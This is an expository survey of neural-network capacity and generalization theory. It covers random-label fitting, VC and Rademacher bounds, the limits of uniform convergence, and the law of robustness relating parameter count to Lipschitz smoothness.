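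The argument is short. Since d + 1 units have output weight +1 and their weight vectors have only d dimensions, these vectors are linearly dependent. There are numbers cⱼ, with squares adding up to 1, for which Σⱼ cⱼwⱼ = 0. Now move each of these units' weight vectors by tcⱼu, where u is any direction and t is small. The first-order changes in the output cancel, which leaves an increase of t²(u·x)² at every point x. If eᵢ is the network's error at point i, the loss changes by a positive multiple of

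t² Σᵢ eᵢ (u·xᵢ)²,

apart from much smaller terms. If this sum is negative for some u, the move reduces the loss. If it is positive, the same move with the other d + 1 units reduces the loss, because their output weights are −1. At a local minimum the sum must therefore be zero for every direction u, which means that the matrix Σᵢ eᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ is zero. For up to d(d + 1)/2 generic points the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ are linearly independent, so every error is zero.

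Gradient descent could still stall at a saddle point, where the loss is flat to first order but falls in some direction. Ge and colleagues therefore add a little random noise when the gradient becomes small, and a small penalty that keeps the weights bounded. They prove that this version reaches any desired error in a polynomial number of steps.

In 784 dimensions, 1,570 units can learn any real labels on up to 307,720 generic points. At that upper limit, the number of units is four times N/d. The theorem still requires 1,570 units for 60,000 points, where N/d is only 77. The proof applies only to quadratic units, and Ge and colleagues note that one-hidden-layer networks with other kinds of unit can have bad local minima.

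### How far training gets on random labels

These theorems don't establish how small a network can be before training fails. Nishiyama and Ohzeki tested this with fully connected networks that had about 10,000 first-layer weights, ranging from about 14 units with 707 inputs to about 141 units with 71 inputs. They trained each network with Adam on Gaussian points with random binary labels, with ten data sets for every setting, and stopped when the loss fell below 10⁻⁵ or after 5,000 passes through the data.

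For ReLU networks of every shape, the final loss rose abruptly at about 2.5 points per weight, well below the predicted capacity of 3.812. With erf units, the result depended on the shape. The networks with the most inputs per unit, which are closest to the theory's assumptions, failed at about 3.8 points per weight, below the predicted 4.186.

Nishiyama and Ohzeki attribute the shortfall to local minima, which they expect to be common once the solutions have split into separate clusters. But for ReLU units the split comes at about 0.9 points per weight, and training still succeeded well beyond that, so the split alone does not stop gradient descent. Training time also rose steeply as the number of points increased, so some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more than 5,000 passes.

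The experiment can't confirm the predicted capacities, because training can fail to find a fit that exists. Nishiyama and Ohzeki point out that fitting more points than the theory allows would have refuted the predictions, but training never did so.

At 2.5 points per weight, a network has 0.4N/d hidden units. For 50,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions, that is 20 ReLU units. The replica calculation predicts 14, and N/d gives 50. So training can fit random binary labels with fewer than N/d units, at least on Gaussian points. But Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that networks usually fit fewer samples of real data than they have parameters. Gaussian points vary equally in all directions and images do not, which may explain much of the difference.

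Annesi and colleagues found a similar gap in tree networks. They trained trees of 100 ReLU units, with 1,000 to 4,000 inputs in total, for up to 100,000 steps. As the networks grew, the change from almost certain success to almost certain failure became sharper, but it still occurred below their calculated capacity of 2.6504.

Annesi and colleagues also studied a simpler nonconvex problem, a single threshold unit with a negative margin, which allows every point to lie up to a fixed distance on the wrong side of the hyperplane. Gradient descent again fell short of capacity, even with up to two million steps. Another algorithm, incremental approximate message passing, provably finds solutions up to capacity when the overlaps between typical solutions cover a continuous range without a gap. Gradient descent fell short with or without a gap, so at least some of the shortfall in this simpler problem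 comes from the algorithm. For networks with a hidden layer, they leave open whether a better algorithm could reach capacity. They suspect that gradient descent is drawn to solutions very unlike the typical ones, and that it fails once it can no longer reach those unusual solutions, even though many typical ones remain.

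## Does the ability to fit random labels rule out generalisation?

A network that can fit any labels could fit random ones perfectly, so a perfect score on its training set is no evidence that it has found a pattern. Classical learning theory guarantees low test error (error on new points from the same source) only for networks too small to fit arbitrary labels. Much larger networks often have low test error too, which this theory does not explain.

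### When low training error guarantees low test error

If a fixed function misclassifies a fraction ε of all new points, the chance that it gets N random examples all right is (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). But training chooses among many functions, and one might fit by luck. If there are G functions, the chance that at least one with error above ε fits every example is at most G e^(−εN). A perfect fit is therefore good evidence that the error is at most ε, as long as ln G is well below εN.

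A network with real-valued weights can compute infinitely many functions. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis dealt with this by comparing the training sample with an imaginary second sample of the same size. Only 2N points then matter, and the network can produce only finitely many labellings of them. That number replaces G, though the constants are worse. If the VC dimension is D, a class can produce at most (eN/D)^D labellings of N points once N exceeds D. This bound grows as a power of N, while the number of possible labellings is 2^N.

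Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, gives the standard bound that follows. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √[(c/N)(D log(N/D) + log(1/δ))],

where c is a constant. The second term is small if there are many times more examples than D.

Baum and Haussler turned this kind of bound into a rule for networks of threshold units. Suppose a network has W weights, including biases, and U units, including the output. If it classifies at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the training examples correctly, and there are at least

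(32W/ε) ln(32U/ε)

of them, it will almost certainly misclassify at most a fraction ε of new points. For 77 hidden units in 784 dimensions and an error of 10%, this comes to about 196 million examples. Baum and Haussler considered the constant 32 an overestimate and suggested W/ε as a rough guide, or ten examples per weight for 90% accuracy. The engineer Bernard Widrow already used that rule of thumb, and they report that it worked fairly well in practice.

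The rough guide limits a network to about εN/d hidden units, which is only seven for 60,000 examples. A network with N/d units exceeds that limit by a factor of 1/ε.

### The guarantee runs out near N/d units

Baum's slab construction shows that m threshold units, with m even, can fit every labelling of any md points in general position. The VC dimension is therefore at least md, which reaches N at a width of about N/d. With 78 units in 784 dimensions, it is at least 61,152. The VC bound then gives no information for 60,000 examples, because the network can fit any labelling of suitable points with zero training error.

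The failure reflects a real limit on learning, not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose we label 120,000 points in general position in 784 dimensions by coin flips, then draw both training and test examples at random from this list. A network of 154 threshold units can represent the labelling exactly. But 60,000 training draws miss about 61% of the list, and no learning algorithm can do better than guess on those points, so the average test error is about 30%. Baum and Haussler use a general theorem of this kind to show that some distributions require order W/ε examples, even if suitable weights exist.

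These hard distributions are artificial, and digit images are not labelled at random. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) also notes that a class may be too rich to be learnable under every distribution, while a particular algorithm can still predict well on a particular one.

There is also an upper limit on the VC dimension. Baum and Haussler prove that it is below 2W log₂(eU) for threshold networks, about 950,000 for the network with 78 hidden units. Many researchers expected the logarithm to be unnecessary, because a single threshold unit has a VC dimension equal to its number of weights. Maass (1994), in *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension*, proved them wrong for networks with two hidden layers. His network with n² log₂ n fittable points has at most about 17n² connections. It works as a lookup table:

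1. Each input names a row, a column and a bit position, with n choices for the row, n for the column and log₂ n for the position.
2. The labels for one row and column form a string of log₂ n bits.
3. The network stores these strings in whole-number weights between 1 and n, and reads out the bit that the input names.

Each weight therefore stores a number of labels proportional to log n. But the constants are small. By these figures, the construction fits more than one label per connection only when n exceeds 2^17 (131,072), when the network has nearly 300 billion connections. Sakurai's results, mentioned earlier, also give a logarithmic gain for one hidden layer.

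*Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Rakhlin, 2019) gives the corresponding limit for ReLU networks as order WL log W, where L is the number of layers. With one hidden layer, this is again W log W. Koiran and Sontag showed in 1995 that the VC dimension of some networks with continuous units is at least W². For ReLU units, Rakhlin's limit allows this only if the number of layers grows almost in proportion to W. The logarithms and extra layers raise the limit, so the guarantee stops applying even sooner.

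### The same networks on true and random labels

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* showed how far practice had moved beyond these guarantees. Chiyuan Zhang and four colleagues trained each network twice, once with the true labels and once with every label replaced by a random class, keeping the images and training settings the same. They trained four networks on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and one on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The table gives accuracies in per cent without weight decay, data augmentation or dropout, which are common ways to discourage overfitting.

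| Network | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| Inception v3 on ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

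Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Not all the fits to random labels are exact. The network with one hidden layer got about 330 of the 50,000 labels wrong, even though it was far wider than N/d. The researchers cropped the images to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, so d is 2,352 and N/d is about 21. Even matching ten exact output values for every image would take only 212 units by the parameter count.

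Random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of pure noise, and started to do so sooner than with real images that had random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images are easier to tell apart than photographs of the same kind of object.

In the first row, the gap between training and test accuracy was about 90 points for random labels and 14 for true ones. A guarantee that depends only on the network and the number of examples has to cover both cases, so it must allow a gap of at least 90 points and cannot explain why the gap for true labels was only 14.

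A network's ability to fit random labels doesn't imply a large gap between training and test error on true labels. Low capacity is sufficient for a small gap but not necessary. For example, the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new point the label of the closest training point, has unlimited capacity because it can fit any labels on distinct points. It still predicts well if nearby points usually share a label. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that neural networks also generalise even though the class of functions available to training isn't simple.

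A guarantee must use something that differed between the two runs to separate them. The labels and the trained weights both differed. The algorithm can be part of the explanation, but only together with the data. Zhang and colleagues point out that this rules out uniform stability as an explanation. Uniform stability measures how much a trained function can change when one training example is replaced, in the worst case over all data, so it is the same for true and random labels.

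Explicit regularisation, meaning deliberate measures against overfitting, does not explain the difference either. The small Inception network reached a test accuracy of 89.05% with data augmentation and weight decay, and 85.75% without them. The effect was larger on ImageNet, 77.84% against 59.80%, but both accuracies are far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Inception v3 still fitted 91.18% of the random labels with weight decay and dropout, although weight decay did stop AlexNet from fitting them.

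### Measuring the size of the weights

One reply is to keep the classical argument but apply it to a smaller class, such as the functions a network can compute with small weights. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit noise on the actual training points. Give each point xᵢ a random sign σᵢ, find the function f in the class with the largest value of

(1/N) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ),

and average this value over the random signs. For functions with outputs between −1 and 1, the result is 1 if the class can fit every labelling exactly. The experiments with random labels suggest a value near 1 for the full class of each network, which leaves the resulting bound useless.

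Limiting the size of the weights can greatly reduce the Rademacher complexity. Take linear functions w·x on N points of length 1, with w no longer than B. The w that best matches random labels σᵢ = ±1 points in the direction of Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ, whose average length is at most √N. The Rademacher complexity is therefore at most B/√N, however many weights there are. For 10,000 points and B = 10, it is at most 0.1, even in a million dimensions.

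Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, showed that a similar result holds with a hidden layer of sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded. The absolute output weights may sum to at most A, and the margin must be at least γ. The largest number of points that the network can label in every possible way with this margin, called the fat-shattering dimension, is then of order A²d/γ², ignoring logarithmic factors. The VC dimension with m hidden units is at least of order md, so (A/γ)² replaces m.

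A sampling argument shows why the width does not matter. We can approximate the network by choosing k hidden units at random, each with a probability proportional to the size of its output weight, and averaging their outputs with the right signs and scale. The result equals the full network's output on average, with a typical error of at most A/√k if each unit's output lies between −1 and 1. About (A/γ)² units are therefore enough to reproduce the output of a network of any width to within γ.

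Fitting every labelling of N points uses up this allowance too, because it requires A/γ to be at least of order √(N/d), up to logarithmic factors. If a network fits the true labels with much smaller weights, the bound is lower for true labels than for random ones, as it must be to explain the experiments.

The constants in Bartlett's result are too large for it to be useful on typical data sets. With 60,000 examples, his conference version gives an error bound below 1 only if the fat-shattering dimension, measured at γ/16, is no more than about 100. The input dimension of MNIST alone is 784. The result also does not cover ReLU units, because their outputs are unbounded.

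Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, get a bound below 1 for wide ReLU networks. Its main term depends on

Σⱼ |aⱼ| ‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁰‖,

where wⱼ⁰ is the starting weight vector of unit j. The starting weights are random and cannot contain information about the labels, so it makes sense to measure only how far training moves them. The bound grows only logarithmically with the width, apart from changes in these distances and in the output weights.

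They tested their bound on 13,007 MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, enlarged to 1,024 pixels, using networks with 64 to 262,144 hidden units. Here N/d is about 13, so the smallest network had about five times that many hidden units and the largest about 20,000 times. The bound stayed below 1 at every width, both on these images and on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars. None of the earlier bounds they compared stayed below 1 in every setting.

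These are easy two-class tasks, and a bound below 1 can still exceed the 50% error of random guessing. Lei and Xie also stopped training once the training error fell below 0.1, or after a fixed number of passes, so the networks did not have to fit every label. The experiment therefore shows that a very wide network can have a nontrivial guarantee, but it gives little information about networks that fit every label.

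Recent assessments of generalisation bounds for larger networks are mostly negative. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes VC bounds as often vacuous for overparameterised networks, and *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) extends this judgement to bounds based on Rademacher complexity and weight size at practical scale. The second paper rates PAC-Bayes bounds more favourably. These apply to weights drawn at random from a distribution, and they grow with that distribution's distance from a reference distribution. They can become informative at practical scale if one tunes the reference along the training path, but then the guarantee depends on that path.

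### Can any uniform bound explain it?

The VC, Rademacher and weight-size bounds all rely on uniform convergence, which means they limit the gap between training and test error for every function in a class at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that such bounds can fail to explain generalisation even when the class contains only functions that training actually produces, all with low test error.

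Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each point has a few useful coordinates, equal to 2yu, where y is its label of −1 or +1 and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√N. It also has q coordinates of pure Gaussian noise, each with variance 32/q. One gradient step from zero sets the useful weights to 2Nu and the noise weights to the sum of the training points' noise, each multiplied by its label. Multiplying the output by the correct label then gives three different results:

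- On a new point, the useful part contributes 4. The noise part has a standard deviation of 32√(N/q), or about 1 for 1,000 training points and a million noise coordinates. Almost every prediction is right.
- On a training point, the point's own noise contributes about 32 more, for a total of about 36. The classifier fits the whole training set.
- If we reverse the noise of a training point, the total becomes about 4 − 32 = −28. The classifier gets every one of these altered points wrong.

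The altered training set has the same distribution as an ordinary random sample, because Gaussian noise is equally likely to have either sign. A uniform bound may exclude a small fraction of possible samples, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. Whichever samples are excluded, some training set and its altered version both remain. The classifier trained on the original set has almost no test error but an error of 1 on the altered set, so the bound must be close to 1.

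Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units. They trained it to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. As the training set grew from 4,096 to 65,536 points, the test error fell roughly like 1/√N. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified this whole set, although the set also looks like an ordinary sample. They conclude that the boundary is simple on a large scale but has small distortions around the training points.

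On real data, too, existing bounds can grow while the test error falls. In five-layer networks trained on MNIST with a batch size of 1, the test error fell like N^(−0.43) as the training set grew, but two well-known bounds rose at least as fast as N^0.68, partly because the weights moved further from their starting values when there were more examples. The problem was less severe with larger batches. Lei and Xie varied the width but not the number of examples on each task, so their experiment does not show whether their bound avoids this problem.

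The theorem applies only to bounds on the gap in both directions, and it does not cover training with explicit regularisation. For deep networks in general, Nagarajan and Kolter offer only a conjecture, but *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) credits them with proving that any uniform bound over a class fixed before seeing the data must be vacuous in deep learning. They prove this only for particular examples, and Lei and Xie's bound, which is uniform over all weights, is a counterexample to the general claim for networks with one hidden layer.

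Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that the method can fail for the trained function itself. They apply it to a surrogate instead, a related function that fits the training data less closely. The gap of the trained function is the sum of three terms:

A network's test error minus its training error equals (the network's test error − the surrogate's test error) + (the surrogate's test error − the surrogate's training error) + (the surrogate's training error − the network's training error).

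Uniform convergence has to control only the middle term. In one of their examples, each input is a string of bits, and the label depends on whether it has more zeros or ones. The learned rule misclassifies only the strings made by flipping every bit of a training point. It therefore fits the training set and has a tiny test error, but the set of strings it misclassifies looks like an ordinary sample.

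The surrogate replaces the first k bits of every training point with fresh random bits. It has the same average test error, and the chance that it misclassifies the opposite of a given training point falls to about 2^(−k). For 60,000 training points of 100 bits each, the paper's bound on the gap is about 0.85 if k is 20 and below 0.001 if k is 30, so replacing a small part of the data is enough for uniform convergence to give a useful bound.

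A second example is linear regression with more weights than data points. The learned predictor is the minimum-norm solution, which is the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Its surrogate is the minimum-norm fit to the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. Under suitable conditions on the inputs, the surrogate has a small uniform gap, and a separate argument shows that fitting the noise adds little test error.

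Both sides therefore agree that a uniform bound on the trained function can fail, and that a simpler function close to it may have a good one. Setting the noise weights to zero in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear classifier also gives such a function. Finding a surrogate for a network trained on real images remains difficult. Negrea and colleagues construct theirs from the true rule or the noise-free labels, which are unknown in practice. If a surrogate does not depend on the training data at all, the middle term vanishes on average, but the last term becomes the gap that the bound was supposed to explain.

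## What does a fit with few units cost in weight size and smoothness?

Bartlett's bound depends on the size of the weights, not on the number of hidden units, so fitting the points with only N/d units does not improve the bound if the weights are huge. The slab construction can need huge weights, which can make the network's output change sharply between nearby inputs.

The example throughout is a million random points in 1,000 dimensions, so N/d is 1,000. All the points are at distance 1 from the origin, and each has a coin-flip label of −1 or +1. The figures leave out constants and logarithms unless stated otherwise.

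### The smallest total weight

Bubeck and colleagues measure the size of the weights by the total weight,

W = Σⱼ |aⱼ| √(‖wⱼ‖² + bⱼ²).

Each hidden unit adds to W the absolute value of its output weight times the Euclidean length of the vector of its input weights and bias. Rescaling a ReLU unit without changing the network's function also leaves W unchanged.

To fit random labels, a ReLU network needs a total weight of at least order √N, however many units it has. The proof takes three steps:

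1. Suppose the network removes at least half of the squared error, so that Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² is at most N/2. Expanding the square shows that Σᵢ yᵢ f(xᵢ) is at least N/4.
2. Rescale every unit so that its input weights and bias together have length 1. The sizes of the output weights then add up to W, so at least one rescaled unit must have a correlation with the labels, Σᵢ yᵢ ReLU(w·xᵢ + b), of size N/(4W) or more.
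3. No single unit correlates that well with coin flips if W is small. For a linear unit, the best correlation averages at most √(2N), by the same calculation as for the Rademacher complexity of linear functions. A standard inequality shows that a ReLU unit can do no better, apart from a constant factor.

So N/(4W) is at most of order √N, and W is at least of order √N. In the example that is about 1,000.

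The slab network needs far more weight than the minimum. Its pairs of ReLU units have weights of order 1/δ, and δ must be small enough that the term δv·x doesn't switch a unit on or off at any data point. Bubeck and colleagues estimate how small that is for random data. Since v·x has to equal −1 or +1 at d points, v needs a length of about √d, which makes v·x of order 1 at the other points. The coordinate u·x, measured across the slab, has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, so among N points the nearest one outside the slab's own batch is only about 1/(N√d) from the hyperplane. Therefore δ is at most of order 1/(N√d), and each unit has a weight of at least order N√d. The N/d slabs together need a weight of at least order N²/√d, which is about 3 × 10¹⁰ in the example, or about 30 million times the minimum.

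The other construction from the same paper, which adds pairs of units with randomly placed gates, needs at least order N√N, or 10⁹.

### The harmonic network

Both constructions have large weights because they subtract nearly identical units. Bubeck and colleagues avoid this with a construction they call the harmonic network, which adds one unit at a time and fits each new unit to the remaining errors.

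A unit starts with random input weights w, which are then shifted by av, where v is a direction chosen from the labels. The useful part of ψ((w + av)·x)/a is the first-order term, ψ′(w·x) v·x, which correlates with the labels. The other terms of the expansion are errors. If a is +δ or −δ with equal probability, the even-order errors average to zero, but the odd-order ones, starting with the third, remain. They are negligible only if δ is small, which makes the factor 1/a large. If a is instead a random complex number of length 1, all the errors average to zero, so a doesn't have to be small.

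A ReLU has no natural extension to complex numbers, so the proof starts with a polynomial of degree q in place of ψ. It then writes the real part of the polynomial's output as an average over ReLU units with real weights. At least one of those units does as well as the average, and the network uses it.

For random points, order N/(dε) units bring the mean squared error down to ε, with a total weight of order √N for any fixed ε. Up to logarithms, both numbers are then as small as possible. The price is accuracy:

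- The fit is only approximate, and the number of units grows like 1/ε instead of log(1/ε). For an error of 1%, that is a factor of 100 instead of about 5.
- The network may miss some points altogether, up to 1/γ² of them, where γ is the largest cosine between two data points. In the example γ is about 0.22, so this is only about 20 points.
- The bound on the number of units contains the factor (ln N)^(q² + q), and q must be large enough to make Nγ^(q−2) at most ½. In the example q is 12, and the factor exceeds 10¹⁷⁰.

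The theorem shows that a network can fit the points with both few units and small weights when N and d are large enough, but it is no help in building one for a million points. A total weight of √N is also too large for Bartlett's bound to guarantee anything, as it must be for any network that can fit random labels. Bubeck and colleagues leave open whether labels with a pattern would need less weight.

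### How steep must the function be?

The Lipschitz constant L is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. If the output at a point is 1, the point must move at least 1/L to bring the output to zero and flip the predicted class. A small L therefore protects against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them.

For ReLU units, L is at most the total weight. In the slab network L is in fact very large, because each gate rises from zero to v·x over a distance of about δ, so its slope there is of order 1/δ, or about 30 million in the example.

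Random labels alone don't force a steep function. The two closest points in the example are still about 1.25 apart, and their labels differ by at most 2, so some function with a Lipschitz constant of about 1.6 passes through all million labels. A small network may be unable to compute it, though. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured that any network with m hidden units that fits such labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order

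√(N/m),

for every ψ that is itself Lipschitz and for weights of any size. With 1,000 units the constant would be at least about 32. Keeping it constant as N grows would take about N units, one per point, which is d times as many as a mere fit requires.

A weaker version follows almost immediately from the bound on total weight. By that bound, Σⱼ |aⱼ|‖wⱼ‖ is at least of order √N for a network without biases. This sum is at most √m ‖a‖s, where ‖a‖ is the Euclidean length of the vector of output weights and s is the largest factor by which the first layer can stretch an input. So ‖a‖s is at least of order √(N/m). But ‖a‖s is only an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network, which can be much smaller because units may be inactive or cancel one another.

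Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj proved the conjecture itself only in special cases, such as N close to d. They also trained ReLU networks on 100 to 2,000 random points and measured the steepest gradient at 1,000 new random points. The steepest gradient grew roughly in proportion to √(N/m). With 10,000 points, it stayed about constant as d increased when m = N, but rose in proportion to √d when m = 10N/d. Sampling can miss the steepest places, so these measurements underestimate L.

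### A law for any model with p parameters

*A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) settled the conjecture for networks with bounded weights. In the same year, Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a much more general result. Any model with p parameters that fits noisy labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order

√(Nd/p),

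up to logarithms. A network with one hidden layer has p close to md, which gives √(N/m) again. The model doesn't have to fit exactly. Its mean squared error on the training points only has to be clearly below the noise level, which is the variance that the labels would still have if we knew the true pattern.

The proof combines counting with a property of high-dimensional space called isoperimetry. If f has Lipschitz constant L and x is a random point on the sphere, f(x) typically differs from its mean by only about L/√d. In 1,000 dimensions with L = 1, that is 0.03. The argument then goes as follows for labels of −1 and +1:

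1. The mean of f is at least 1 away from one of the two labels, which is about √d/L standard deviations. The chance that f takes that value at a random point is at most about e^(−d/L²), leaving out constants.
2. About half of the points have that label, so a fixed f fits all N labels with a probability of at most about e^(−Nd/L²).
3. A fine grid over p parameters of limited size contains about e^p functions, if we ignore logarithms. One of them can fit only if p is at least of order Nd/L².

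Step 1 gives no improvement once L reaches about √d, because a function that steep can easily take both values. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) makes the same point about the general inequality, which improves on an ordinary bound for bounded functions only when L is below that level. For a network with m = N/d units, √(N/m) equals √d, which is exactly that level.

The noise is essential because without it, a smooth true function could match every label, and a small model might compute it. The distribution of the points matters too. For arbitrary bounded data, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) gives a corresponding bound of only √(N/p), which does not constrain networks with more parameters than points.

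*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) treats a case in between, distributions with heavier tails than a Gaussian, such as independent Laplace coordinates. The original rate still holds if p times a logarithm is at most 61N, which covers networks with not many more than N/d units. For larger networks, the guarantee weakens to order N√d/p. In the example, this weaker guarantee rules out a constant L only below about 32,000 units, instead of a million. Peter also shows that the weaker rate is the true one for some of these distributions when p is very large.

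### Why the size of the weights matters in the proof

The grid in step 3 needs weights of limited size. Bubeck and Sellke let the limit grow like any fixed power of N and d, which covers most networks anyone would train. Without a limit, their law fails for networks with two hidden layers, which they call three-layer networks because they also count the output layer.

The counterexample has a single adjustable parameter. The signs of the d coordinates divide the sphere into 2^d cells, and most of the random points have a cell to themselves if N is at most 2^d/100. There are 2^(2^d) ways to label the cells. Each labeling has a number and a corresponding function that changes gradually near the cell boundaries, with a Lipschitz constant of order d^1.5. A theorem of Kolmogorov and Arnold shows that a small network can represent each of these functions, and the parameter selects the function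 by its number.

This network fits at least three quarters of the random labels. By the law, a network with one parameter should have a Lipschitz constant of order √(Nd), which is exponentially large in d when N is close to its limit. But the parameter can be as large as 2^(2^d), and the activation function is too complicated for Bubeck and Sellke to write down. They don't know whether anything similar is possible with ReLU networks.

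### Kinks that cannot cancel

The original conjecture concerned one hidden layer and weights of any size, so it remained open until July 2026. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, then proved it up to a logarithm for ReLU and all other continuous piecewise-linear units. The Lipschitz constant is at least of order

√(N/(m log(mNd))).

The proof puts the grid over the functions a network can compute instead of over its weights:

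1. Rewrite the network as a linear function plus a constant plus Σⱼ αⱼ ReLU(uⱼ·x − tⱼ), where every uⱼ has length 1 and every unit has a different hyperplane. Units that share a hyperplane merge into one, so two weights of +1,000,000 and −1,000,000 on the same hyperplane simply disappear.
2. Pick a point on the hyperplane of unit j that lies on none of the others. Near this point all the other units are linear, so when we cross the hyperplane at right angles, the slope of f changes by exactly αⱼ.
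3. If f has Lipschitz constant L, the slopes on both sides lie between −L and L. Hence |αⱼ| is at most 2L. (For points restricted to the sphere the limit has an extra factor that depends on tⱼ.)
4. The linear part is then bounded as well. A grid of about e^(md) functions, again ignoring logarithms, comes close to every network with Lipschitz constant L, whatever its original weights were. The isoperimetry argument finishes the proof.

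The slab network illustrates step 3. Its huge weights belong to pairs of nearly parallel hyperplanes. The weights in each pair cancel beyond both hyperplanes but can't cancel between them, where the function is extremely steep.

The argument fails on a circle because a line meets a circle in only two points, and other lines can pass through each of them, so kinks can cancel. Shmalo gives an example with four units. The theorem for points on a sphere therefore requires at least three dimensions. It also counts distinct hyperplanes instead of units, so redundant units don't help.

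The logarithm matters at realistic sizes. With 1,000 units in the example, log(mNd) is about 28, which lowers the bound from 32 to 6 even if we set the unknown constant to 1. Shmalo can remove N from the logarithm when the number of points is much larger than md², but nobody has shown whether the law needs a logarithm.

The case of smooth units with unlimited weights is also open. The difference [ψ(u·x + η) − ψ(u·x)]/η has weights of order 1/η, but if ψ is smooth, the large terms cancel and the difference stays smooth as η shrinks, so a small Lipschitz constant no longer limits the weights. For arbitrary Lipschitz units, Shmalo proves the conjectured rate only for networks with at most about log N/log log N units, which is around 5 in the example. With four or more units, the proof also requires the dimension to exceed a power of N that rises with the number of units. Networks this small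 can fit a large set of random labels only with an unusual ψ such as the sawtooth.

### Can a network be as smooth as the law allows?

With one unit per point, a ReLU network comes close to the smoothest possible fit. Shmalo's version uses 2N units:

f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ ρ(xᵢ·x), with ρ(t) = 4[ReLU(t − ¾) − ReLU(t − 1)].

Each term is a bump that equals yᵢ at its own data point and falls to zero where the cosine with xᵢ drops to ¾, about 41 degrees away. If no two data points have a cosine above ⅛, they are at least about 83 degrees apart and the bumps don't overlap. The slope of a bump along the sphere is at most 4 × √(1 − 9/16) = √7. Converting distances along the sphere to straight-line distances multiplies this bound by at most π/2, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 4.2 for any N. On the sphere xᵢ·x never exceeds 1, so the second ReLU in each pair always outputs zero, and the N first ReLUs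 alone would give the same values there.

In the example, some pairs of points have cosines of about 0.22, so these bumps would overlap. The slightly narrower bumps 5 ReLU(xᵢ·x − 0.8) stay separate as long as the cosine between any two points is at most 0.28, and the Lipschitz constant is then at most 3π/2, or about 4.7.

At the other end, near N/d units, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj reach the conjectured rate with units that raise their input to a power. The simplest case is f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)². At each data point xⱼ, the j-th term gives the right label, and the other terms add random errors that total about √N/d, which is small if N is well below d². The function is a quadratic form, so d quadratic units can compute it, and its Lipschitz constant is of order √(N/d). The same idea works with higher even powers when N is close to that power of d. These fits are approximate and use more than N/d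 units by a logarithmic factor.

For widths in between, the best known ReLU construction divides the points into groups of N/m with the same label and assigns one unit to each group. The resulting network has a Lipschitz constant of order N/m, up to a logarithmic factor, rather than √(N/m).

| Hidden units | Lower limit, √(N/m) | Group construction, N/m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 32 | 1,000 |
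| 10,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |

Bubeck and Sellke reach √(Nd/p) over almost the whole range by projecting the points to p/N dimensions and placing bumps there, but the resulting functions are not one-hidden-layer networks.

Experiments don't settle which column is closer to the truth. Shmalo trained ReLU networks on 192 points in 24 dimensions with a penalty meant to keep them smooth. The measured Lipschitz constant was 5.5 with 24 units and still 4.8 with 384, while √(N/m) fell from 2.8 to 0.7. But the penalty was essentially the total weight, and its smallest possible value hardly depends on the number of units, so it may have been the wrong penalty for finding the smoothest fit.

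### Robustness and test error

Under the law, a network with few parameters that fits noisy labels is steep somewhere, whatever training method we use. Bubeck and Sellke show that this remains true if we train a large network and then compress it into a small one, unless the large network is exponentially large. Stopping training once the error reaches the noise level avoids the limit, because the law applies only to fits with error below that level.

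The Lipschitz constant measures a function's steepest slope, so a large one doesn't mean that most inputs are vulnerable. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the labels while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. A large network also isn't necessarily robust. Peter cites a 2023 analysis by Bombari and coauthors in which random features models remain sensitive to small input changes at every size, while certain neural tangent models become robust once p reaches about Nd.

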